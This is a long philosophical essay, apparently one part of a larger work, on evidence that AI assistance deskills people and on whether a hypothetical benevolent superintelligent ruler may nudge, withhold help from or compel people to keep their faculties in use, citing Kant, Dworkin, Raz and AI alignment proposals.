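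The kind of explanation an AI gives can also affect how well people do later without its help. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people recommended exercises with an AI's help. Those who saw explanations contrasting the AI's choice with an alternative did better on their own immediately afterwards than those who saw explanations of the AI's choice alone.

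People can perform better with AI without learning. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a trial in which almost 1,000 management consultants did better on data science tasks when they had AI. But Shen and Tamkin cite a study of non-technical consultants by Wiles and colleagues, who compared AI to an "exoskeleton" because the consultants lost the added ability when they no longer had AI.

These trials are fairly encouraging, because the ruler could teach at least as well as the Harvard tutor and would know when to withhold an answer. However, the people in these trials had come to learn, and a ruler that taught well only when asked would do little for a person who saw no reason to ask.

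### Experienced doctors

The best-known evidence that people lose skills they already have comes from colonoscopy, a bowel examination in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to point out possible growths. The doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience. In examinations without the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

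Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop, but the study did not assign doctors at random to use AI, so something else may have changed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the published objections. Patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and nobody recorded how long the doctors spent looking. The average number of adenomas per examination and the number of advanced ones did not fall significantly. Budzyń and colleagues add that the centres became much busier, with examinations in the study rising from 795 to 1,382, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists.

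Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had earlier found without it. Trials generally find that such systems raise detection, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been more hurried. The doctors may also have become less attentive in every examination.

If a change in the doctors did cause the drop, their skill probably hadn't faded from disuse. They still did 648 examinations without AI in the later period, not many fewer than before. The drop is also too fast. Detection fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a loss of about 21% in three months, and at that rate the doctors would keep only 39% of their original detection rate after a year. A one-time lapse in concentration is more plausible, and Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible.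 Such a lapse may be just as dangerous for patients, but people can recover their attention much faster than a lost skill.

So the study lends little support to the 10% yearly fading assumed for B. It doesn't refute the assumption either, because the doctors gave up only some of their practice, while B gives up almost all of his. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* concludes that the field evidence for AI making people less capable when they work without it consists of this contested study, a precedent from aviation, and findings that are small or only correlational. It contrasts these with a large body of evidence on earlier technologies that points the other way.

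Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, explains that larger data sets have not settled the matter because AI companies can see which tasks people do with their systems, but not whether those people could do the tasks alone. B's decline would be hard to notice for the same reason.

### Practice, teachers and a shared sense that a skill matters

Most of these studies treat a skill as something one person has or lacks. The philosopher Avigail Ferdman argues in *AI deskilling is a structural problem* (2025) that people develop abilities through a slow process that depends on others, which she calls habituation. They try something, make mistakes, and adjust to the demands of each new case. They usually need a mentor to show them how, and from the mentor they also gradually learn to see the skill as worth having.

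On this account, a child who hears a parent play the violin every evening, badly but with obvious love, may have a better chance of learning than a child with a perfect machine teacher and no musicians around her. Ferdman adds that people who develop an ability only to a shallow level never learn to value mastery of it. If there are enough such people, the next generation will have few mentors and little encouragement to learn.

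A modest change in how highly a town values music could decide whether violin playing spreads or declines there, even if no individual player loses any skill. Suppose 100 people in the town play the violin, and each passes it on to an average of 0.8 new players in the next generation. There would be 33 players after five generations and 11 after ten. If each passed it on to an average of 1.1 people instead, there would be 161 after five generations.

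Ferdman calls surroundings "capacity-hostile" when they give people few occasions to use their abilities and discourage them from looking for others. She doesn't object to all automation, since a washing machine frees people from drudgery, but she worries about the cumulative effect of machines taking over writing, planning, navigation and much else at once. She also thinks it unrealistic to expect people to resist this by willpower, and the crowd workers who used AI against instructions are evidence for her view.

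Her argument is philosophical, and she did not test it experimentally. But it fits Marienthal, where people stopped reading together, and it explains why a lottery winner surrounded by busy friends might stay busy. If she is right, studies of isolated users may underestimate the long-term effect of AI. Professional pride still seems strong, however. Scientific American reports a survey of American health-care workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried that relying on AI would make them lose their skills. People who worry about losing a skill still think it matters, although physicians and nurses have patients who need it.

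Ferdman's account is less persuasive about the limits of machine teachers. Ferdman thinks people best learn to value abilities by doing things together in person, but a superintelligent ruler could arrange this by bringing learners together with good human teachers instead of teaching them itself.

### From fractions to practical reason

Losing a particular skill may not matter much. Ferdman points out that people have always let skills such as basket-weaving lapse and used the time to learn others. But she thinks it is always bad to lose the core capacities to know, create, form relationships and exercise one's will. Navigation and working with fractions are particular skills, like basket-weaving. Practical reason is a core capacity, but few studies have come close to testing it.

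Surveys have linked frequent use of AI to weaker critical thinking, and office workers say they put less mental effort into tasks when they use it. Shen and Tamkin note that such surveys can't show that AI is the cause, because people who dislike thinking hard may use it more. The closest thing to an experimental test is the skipping of problems in the online trials, which matters because almost any plan takes persistence. But someone who skips a fraction problem whose answer nobody will ever use may still work for years to repair a friendship, in which case she has judged sensibly what deserves her effort.

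Ferdman's main example is the personal assistant that plans a person's life. She describes a scheduling app that prompts its users each morning to choose their priorities, fits tasks into the day, and reminds them to take breaks. She fears that people who rely on such tools will change from plan-formers, who decide what to do, into plan-followers, who respond to prompts. She cites a report in which organizing one's life and finding purpose were the second and third most common uses of language models. But she grants that handing over one's timetable does no harm if it leaves more room for using one's capacities elsewhere.

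None of the trials tests that fear. Researchers would have to follow people who let an AI make their personal decisions for years, then see how they managed a decision alone. Until someone does this, the claim that practical reason would fade in the way a programming skill fails to form is a guess. People also get a great deal of practice at it outside work, in raising children, settling quarrels and choosing whom to trust. Under the ruler they would keep practicing unless they handed over those decisions too.

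### How the predictions have fared

Swedish lottery winners became much less idle than we would expect if necessity mattered mainly as a motive. This is evidence against the crudest version of Mill's view, but many of the winners still needed to work, so it doesn't show how people would behave if they never needed money again. Marienthal is the best evidence for Mill's fear, and he could also cite the online participants who gave up when there was no penalty for doing so.

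Little evidence so far supports the prediction that people freed from necessity will take up demanding activities. Lottery winners became more satisfied, but nobody has shown that they became more skilled. The Americans who received a guaranteed income mostly took more leisure. A defender of Marx can fairly reply that neither group had the time, tools and company that he thought people needed.

The view that necessity mainly supplies training fits the AI trials best. People learned less when a machine removed their mistakes, and good teaching prevented most of the harm or even produced better results than an ordinary class. These results concern learners, so they bear more on how a child could grow up like A than on how an adult like B might decline. There is little evidence that comfort would cause the ruler's first generation of adults to lose their mental abilities. There is more reason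 to worry about their children, who could get the answer to every question before ever trying to work one out. The lottery winners' children did as well as anyone else's, but they still had to do their own schoolwork.

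## What a ruler may do to keep human faculties in use

Suppose the ruler's second generation of subjects grows up like A, perfectionists are right that this is a loss, and the subjects like their lives as they are. The ruler could teach them, tempt them, stop doing things for them, or change what they want. Showing that an active life is better doesn't settle whether the ruler may do any of these things.

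### The case for promoting good lives

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, state perfectionists presume that anyone who thinks some lives are better than others has a reason to favour institutions that help people lead the better ones, unless something defeats that reason. Most perfectionist policies are mild. *Perfectionism*, an encyclopedia article by Mang and Chan (2022), lists museum subsidies, public libraries, support for athletes and lessons about the harm of recreational drugs.

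The philosopher Joseph Raz argues that valuable pursuits depend on political support, and that strict neutrality "would undermine the chances of survival of many cherished aspects of our culture". An orchestra needs teachers, a hall and an audience, and a population devoted to ease may provide none of them. Raz values autonomy highly, but he thinks it is worth having only when people use it on something worthwhile. So a government that closes off worthless options while leaving plenty of good ones may do people no harm. He also thinks a government may use coercion to stop people from harming themselves or others.

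Perfectionists can accept this without believing that one way of life is best. Steven Wall proposes that a state should be neutral between ideals that reason can't rank. A ruler that followed his principle would support music and boatbuilding equally if neither is better, but it wouldn't have to treat A's ease as equal to them.

Sen and Nussbaum hope to avoid perfectionism by protecting people's options and letting them choose. Jansson (2016), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, argues that Sen fails because he assumes that critical reflection on one's values is good. If Jansson is right, even a ruler that only wanted A to reflect on her life would be promoting a contested ideal.

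### The case for neutrality

Opponents hold that the state should be neutral between rival ideas of the good life. Some would let it promote an ideal only with the consent of the governed, and others only when society broadly agrees on the ideal. A third group would forbid it to justify its actions by ideals that reasonable people dispute. Strangely, requiring broad agreement would let the ruler promote ease but not effort if everyone has grown up like A and thinks ease is best.

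John Rawls, the most influential defender of neutrality, thought that people need a secure conviction that their plan of life is worth carrying out. Official praise for the violin could undermine that conviction in people who prefer the beach. Wall replies that people have an interest in leading a worthwhile life, not just in being sure that their life is worthwhile. But if the ruler persuades A that her life is second-rate, she loses her confidence today and may not have a better life for years.

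Jonathan Quong objects that perfectionist policies deny citizens' equal status by presuming that some of them can't form and revise their own view of the good. Perfectionists answer that everyone makes mistakes. A government that enforces a disputed principle of justice also presumes its opponents are wrong, and few people think this denies them equal status. The answer is less reassuring when a ruler judges every question better than its subjects do, because it could then correct any of their decisions.

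Will Kymlicka objects that perfectionist policies fail by their own standard. He writes that "no life goes better by being led from the outside" according to values the person doesn't endorse. His argument relies on the endorsement constraint, discussed below.

### Which objections a superintelligent ruler would escape

Many people oppose state perfectionism because they distrust governments. Officials may have false beliefs about the good, favour their friends' hobbies, or use a policy on the arts to silence critics. The ruler is competent and benevolent by assumption, so these objections don't apply to it.

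Part of Mill's case against interference is also weaker when the ruler is a superintelligence. In *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin finds two kinds of argument in Mill, one from utility and one from the absolute value of free choice. He points out that the argument from utility establishes only a presumption against interference. A human official can rarely know enough to overcome that presumption, but a superintelligence often could.

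However, knowing more facts may not be enough, because two people can agree on every fact about the lives of A and C and still disagree about which is better. A superintelligent ruler can answer the objection that it doesn't know what is good only if there is a truth about the good for it to discover.

Knowing what is good for people doesn't give a ruler the authority to impose it. A doctor may know what her neighbour should eat, but that gives her no right to empty his fridge. In *Liberal Equality*, Clayton (2014) raises Rawls's related worry that basing politics on an account of the good life threatens citizens' political autonomy. Pettit and Begon would add that people who can't dismiss the ruler depend on its favour, however wise its advice.

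There is more disagreement about what respect requires. On one view, the ruler respects A if it treats her as someone who can respond to reasons and honestly explains why it favours music. On the other, it must also respect the convictions she has formed reasonably and regards as part of who she is. Nussbaum defends a version of the second view, arguing that a government that denigrates people's deepest doctrines suggests that those people are worth less than other citizens. This view may protect A if a life of ease is her considered ideal, but it protects B less if he swims every day only out of habit.

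Jeremy Waldron objects that changing the payoffs of people's choices to improve them can be manipulative and insulting. George Sher replies that governments can't avoid shaping preferences, so doing it on purpose need not leave people any less autonomous. Sher's reply is especially strong here, because the ruler will influence what people want whatever it does. But the ruler can still choose whether to influence them openly and whether to let them hear opposing views.

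### Kant's limit

In *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, Kant argues that nobody can perfect another person. He says that everyone has a duty to pursue their own perfection and the happiness of others, and that these can't be swapped for their own happiness and the perfection of others. A person's perfection consists in being able to set her own ends according to her own idea of duty, so requiring someone else to do this for her is a contradiction. Other people can force her to act, but they can't force her to adopt an end.

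The ruler could make A sit at a piano for an hour a day, and might even write a concert pianist's skill directly into her brain. But however clever or kind the ruler was, playing would become her own aim only if she adopted it.

A critic can say that Kant's claim is true only by definition. If perfection means setting one's own ends, nobody else can supply it, but a ruler might be satisfied with giving A strong legs and a good ear. This objection seems right, and it shows that Kant's limit protects practical reason much more than physical skill. The limit also rules out less than it appears to, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people can still create conditions in which others are likely to develop themselves.

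Kant wouldn't approve of A's life. He thinks everyone has a duty to cultivate their faculties, whether or not it brings any advantage, to be ready for whatever ends they may later adopt. A ruler that does all the work wouldn't cancel this duty. But Kant lets people decide how far to go and in what direction, and he thinks it's up to them alone to hold themselves to it.

Kant says we have a duty not to tempt people into what their conscience may later torment them for. If B will bitterly regret his wasted talent, the ruler has a reason not to make idleness as tempting as it can. Kant also says that people must decide for themselves what belongs to their happiness, but that a benefactor may refuse to give them things he doesn't consider part of it, unless they have a right to them. This seems to permit the ruler to stop doing people's mathematics for them, but it wouldn't permit the ruler to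 stop feeding them if it controls all the farmland, because they would then have a strong claim to the food.

### Dworkin's endorsement constraint

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin holds that nothing improves a person's life unless she endorses it. Religious worship is the most persuasive example. If the police march a man to church every Sunday and he thinks the service is nonsense, he gains nothing from it.

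Dworkin bases the constraint on his challenge model, according to which a good life is a skilful response to the challenge of living. He argues that other people can't improve this challenge by simplifying it in advance. He uses this argument to object to governments that screen out bad options, but it also counts against a ruler that solves every problem before anyone faces it.

*Perfectionism and Endorsement Constraint* (Sládeček, 2021) distinguishes a strong and a weak reading of the constraint. On the strong reading, an activity that a person doesn't endorse is worthless. Hurka finds this absurd, and Sládeček gives the example of Kafka, who disapproved of his own novels though they are masterpieces. The example isn't decisive, because a great novel can be good for its readers without having been good for its author. On the weak reading, endorsement only adds to the value. Suppose playing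 music is worth 8 points to someone who endorses it and 5 to someone who doesn't, and ease is worth 4. Compelling an unwilling person to play would still improve his life by a point. Hurka concludes that only the strong reading supports neutrality.

People can also come to endorse something after a ruler has pushed them into it. Dworkin counts some later endorsement, but not endorsement manufactured by, for example, brainwashing. *Liberalism and Paternalism* (2009) calls his limits arbitrary. Wilkinson (2003), in *Against Dworkin's Endorsement Constraint*, rejects the constraint, partly because it leads to no sensible conclusion when people change their minds. In a note, he mentions Parfit's example of poets whose judgement of their own work gets worse with age. If an old poet renounces the poems of her youth, it is hard to believe that writing them has stopped being good for her.

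Philosophers also disagree about what makes endorsement genuine. According to Wilkinson's notes, L. W. Sumner thinks it can be genuine even if it began with indoctrination. Another possible test, which Wilkinson finds in Sher, is whether the person now responds to reasons. A former conscript who has come to love running passes this test if he would stop once he learned it was ruining his knees.

### A hundred people who prefer ease

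A hypothetical example shows how much the constraint limits a ruler. A hundred people prefer ease. If the ruler offers them interesting challenges, 30 accept and are glad they did. If it helps them only with food, safety and medicine, 90 take up something difficult, and 60 of these later endorse it. The ruler could also withhold help only from people who ask it to, as a smoker might ask a friend to hide her cigarettes.

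| Policy (invented figures) | Become active | Endorse it | Active but don't endorse it | Idle, with less help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer challenges | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Withhold help from everyone | 90 | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Withhold help from 50 volunteers | 50 | 45 | 5 | 0 |

If only endorsed benefits count, withholding help from everyone is the best option, scoring 60 against 30 for offering help. The constraint of counting only endorsed benefits was meant to protect people from this sort of interference, but here it favors interfering.

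The ruler should also count the losses to the other 40 people, who are either doing something they don't value or sitting idle without help. Suppose each of them loses *x* points for every point that an endorser gains. Withholding help then produces a net gain of 60 − 40*x* points, compared with 30 from making offers, so it is the better policy if *x* is less than 0.75.

Some of the 60 endorsements may be sour grapes. The ruler can check this by offering the help again. If 50 of the 60 carry on without it, most of the endorsement was probably genuine. If only 20 do, offering challenges was the better policy. But people may also accept the help out of weakness of will, and this test can't distinguish that from sour grapes. The crowd workers who used AI against instructions show how hard it can be to leave help alone.

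Relying on later endorsement at all is also a problem. If the ruler had left the hundred people alone, most of them would probably have endorsed their easy lives. Each policy produces people who approve of it, so counting their approval favours whichever policy is most persuasive.

If the 60 endorsements are genuine and the burdens are moderate, an objection to withholding help must be based on authority or autonomy. One such objection is that the ruler had no right to decide for people who had asked it not to, even if they were later grateful. A woman may be happy in the marriage her parents arranged and still think they had no right to arrange it.

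Withholding help only from volunteers avoids most of this objection. It produces 45 endorsements rather than 60, but nobody loses help without asking to. The volunteers need some protection against their own impulses, or they will cancel whenever practice gets dull. Requiring a month's notice might be enough, and it would still let the five who regret volunteering leave fairly soon.

### Seven means, from the mildest to the most intrusive

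Any of these policies can defeat its own aim by producing activity without the judgement and interest that made it worth promoting.

| Means | How it can defeat its own aim | A sign that this is happening |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Pupils learn to repeat that effort is good | They stop when school ends and can't say why anyone would continue |
| Offers | People work only for the reward | Hardly anyone continues once the rewards stop |
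| Defaults | People follow a setting they never chose | Most don't know that they can change it |
| Withheld help | People give up, or do the minimum and resent it | They drop the activity as soon as the help returns |
| Concealed challenges | Their achievements rest on a lie | The ruler has to tell more lies to protect the first |
| Altered desires | The ruler sets their aims for them | They can't say what would change their minds |
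| Compulsion | They obey instead of deciding | They stop when nobody is checking |

The strongest case is for education, because people can't choose a pursuit they have never heard of. Sládeček describes compulsory schooling as a legitimate form of mild coercion. Pupils may not want to read Shakespeare, but they can come to understand why others do. He thinks the state may also influence what adults endorse, if it doesn't manipulate or deceive them. An adult who changes her mind this way can say that she used to endorse one activity and has since seen evidence against it. The ruler would have to be careful, since it could probably win any argument with A, whichever side it took.

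People are free to decline offers. In Sládeček's example, a council builds running paths and subsidizes a swimming pool but does nothing for people who prefer reality television. He thinks the viewers have no reasonable complaint, because the council hasn't insulted them or stopped them from watching. But a ruler with unlimited resources could make offers that few people would refuse. If it gave a private island to anyone who learned the cello, many people would learn, most of them probably to get the island.

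Defaults are hard to object to in principle because some default is unavoidable. When a child asks the ruler for the answer to a sum, the ruler must begin with either the answer or a hint. In the AI trials, tutors that gave hints did much less harm to learning than systems that gave answers. *Libertarian Paternalism and the Problem of Preference Architecture* argues that a government can set defaults without being perfectionist if it promotes goods that any rational and reasonable person wants, and if citizens openly debate which of these goods take priority. Under the ruler, people could vote on whether hints or answers should come first, and anyone who disliked the result could change their own setting.

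Withholding help is more intrusive, though it may look like doing nothing. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a definition that counts omissions as paternalistic if they interfere with someone's decisions, against her will and for her own good. A neighbour who won't do my tax return leaves me free to ask someone else, but nobody else can do what the ruler does. The best argument for withholding help is that it could give people back some of what D has. If the ruler really won't mend the village's bridge, whoever mends it has made a difference. The policy has to exempt people who need the help, such as the disabled woman who can't leave her house alone.

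The ruler could also deceive the villagers into building the same bridge. It could let the old one collapse, claim that it had run out of steel, and leave the villagers to replace the bridge themselves. They might be prouder of this bridge than of anything they had done before. But the emergency would be staged, so their pride would rest partly on a false belief, like that of someone in Nozick's experience machine. They also couldn't endorse the deception without knowing about it, and telling them would end it. If one villager found out, everyone would have reason to doubt every other crisis they had overcome.

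Altering people's desires would work better than any of these if the ruler cared only about results. All 100 people would become active and would endorse it, which is why Dworkin has to exclude manufactured endorsement. On Kant's view, none of them would have adopted the aim. Education also changes what people want, so it is hard to draw a line between the two, but a good teacher gives pupils reasons they can test and reject. It may also matter who asks for the change. A man who loves the piano but can't make himself practise might ask the ruler to strengthen his desire to practise, much as an addict might ask for a drug to weaken a craving.

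Compulsion is conventionally treated as a last resort, although some people would rather be compelled than have the ruler alter their desires, since a conscript, for example, can still hate the army. Compulsion could also get beginners through the dull first year of learning the cello, which many adults would never finish by choice. Hurka accepts mild coercion when it leaves a person better off, but even he considers it a clumsy way to promote the good. It is clumsiest as a way to exercise the faculty of practical reason, because a person who practises because she must is using very little of it.

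### Children, and adults who never developed

Nussbaum thinks people should decide for themselves whether to use their capabilities, but she makes an exception for children. She thinks governments may require children to do certain things, such as attend school, because their capabilities as adults depend on it. On this view, the ruler may make A's daughter learn to read, argue and play an instrument, whether or not she wants to.

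If the exception depends on what a person can do and not on age, it may seem to cover A herself, who has never made a difficult decision and in some ways is no better prepared for life than a child.

There are good reasons to resist this. Compulsory schooling ends at a known age, and the pupil can then give it all up. A's lessons would have no end date unless the ruler set one, and the ruler would also judge whether she was ready. Ten years of lessons would also interrupt a life in which she already has friends, habits and views about how to live, which a five-year-old mostly doesn't have yet. The most important reason is that the ruler brought her up. If leaving people undeveloped gave it authority over them as adults, it could gain power by neglecting its schools.

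The ruler still owes her something. It could offer her the education she missed, let her try it for a few months, and ask her again every few years. She may need a little practice even to understand the offer, which is the strongest reason to press her to try. If she declines after trying it, her refusal deserves more weight than the one she gave before she knew anything about what she was refusing.

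### What writers on AI propose

Some of these questions already arise for AI assistants. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should build systems that support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. Its authors include researchers from Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

They trace the idea partly to Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition*, a 2004 proposal for what a superintelligence should aim at. Yudkowsky thought people's present wishes were too confused and self-destructive to follow, so the system should work out what humanity would want if people were wiser, knew more and had longer to think. For B, this could mean that the ruler refuses to help him today because a wiser B would have wanted it to refuse.

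The proposal answers the worry that the ruler is imposing its own values, but it has two weaknesses. First, the wiser B has a highly developed mind, so he may favour an active life for the same reason that Mill's judges do, and A's wiser self would differ from her even more than B's does from him. Second, correctly predicting that someone would agree does not amount to getting their agreement. A surgeon who correctly predicts that a patient would consent after a week's thought still has to ask him.

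Yudkowsky doesn't want a superintelligence to manage people's lives in detail. In keeping with his complaint about Banks's Culture, he has suggested that it might do better to improve the background rules people live under than to choose outcomes for them. It could abolish fatal accidents, for instance, but leave climbers to find their own way up a mountain. But if it does this because it has extrapolated people's wishes, they will be independent only because the system decided they would want to be.

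Laukkonen and colleagues don't assume that human wishes would converge on a single answer. They contrast "consented guidance", in which a user authorizes a system to hold her to her own higher goals, with "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets the goals. They compare good guidance to the advice of a doctor or lawyer, who knows more than the client but leaves the final decision to her. The policy of withholding help only from people who volunteer fits this model. They also insist that people be free to choose a system that simply follows instructions, so B could refuse guidance altogether.

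Laukkonen and colleagues suggest a way to tell whether an assistant helps a person grow or makes her dependent. They would check whether it helps her finish a task while also building her skill to do it alone, or at least to supervise it like an expert. They call for studies that follow people over time, because most current tests assess a single answer and can't detect the difference. They leave open when a system may resist a user's request for the sake of her long-term good.

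AI developers have published their own rules. OpenAI's Model Spec, first released in May 2024, tells its assistant to support people's ties to the rest of the world and to avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on it. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, issued in January 2026, accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want a lesson in writing it, but that changes if she has said she wants to improve.

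This is close to Dworkin's constraint and sensible for an assistant, but it would do little for B. He has never said he wants to keep up his skills, and on reflection he might endorse each of the thousands of small requests that together weaken them.

A ruler also can't simply adopt an assistant's rules, because the same act has different effects when a ruler does it. A student who wants an answer but gets a hint from an assistant can close the program, try a competitor or ask her brother, but if the ruler gives her the hint, she has nowhere else to go. Laukkonen and colleagues want many developers, communities and institutions to shape AI systems, so that no single body decides what flourishing means. A ruler could imitate this by running a dozen services with different policies and letting each village choose one. The villagers would have a real choice between hints and answers, but the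 ruler would still have decided which policies to offer.
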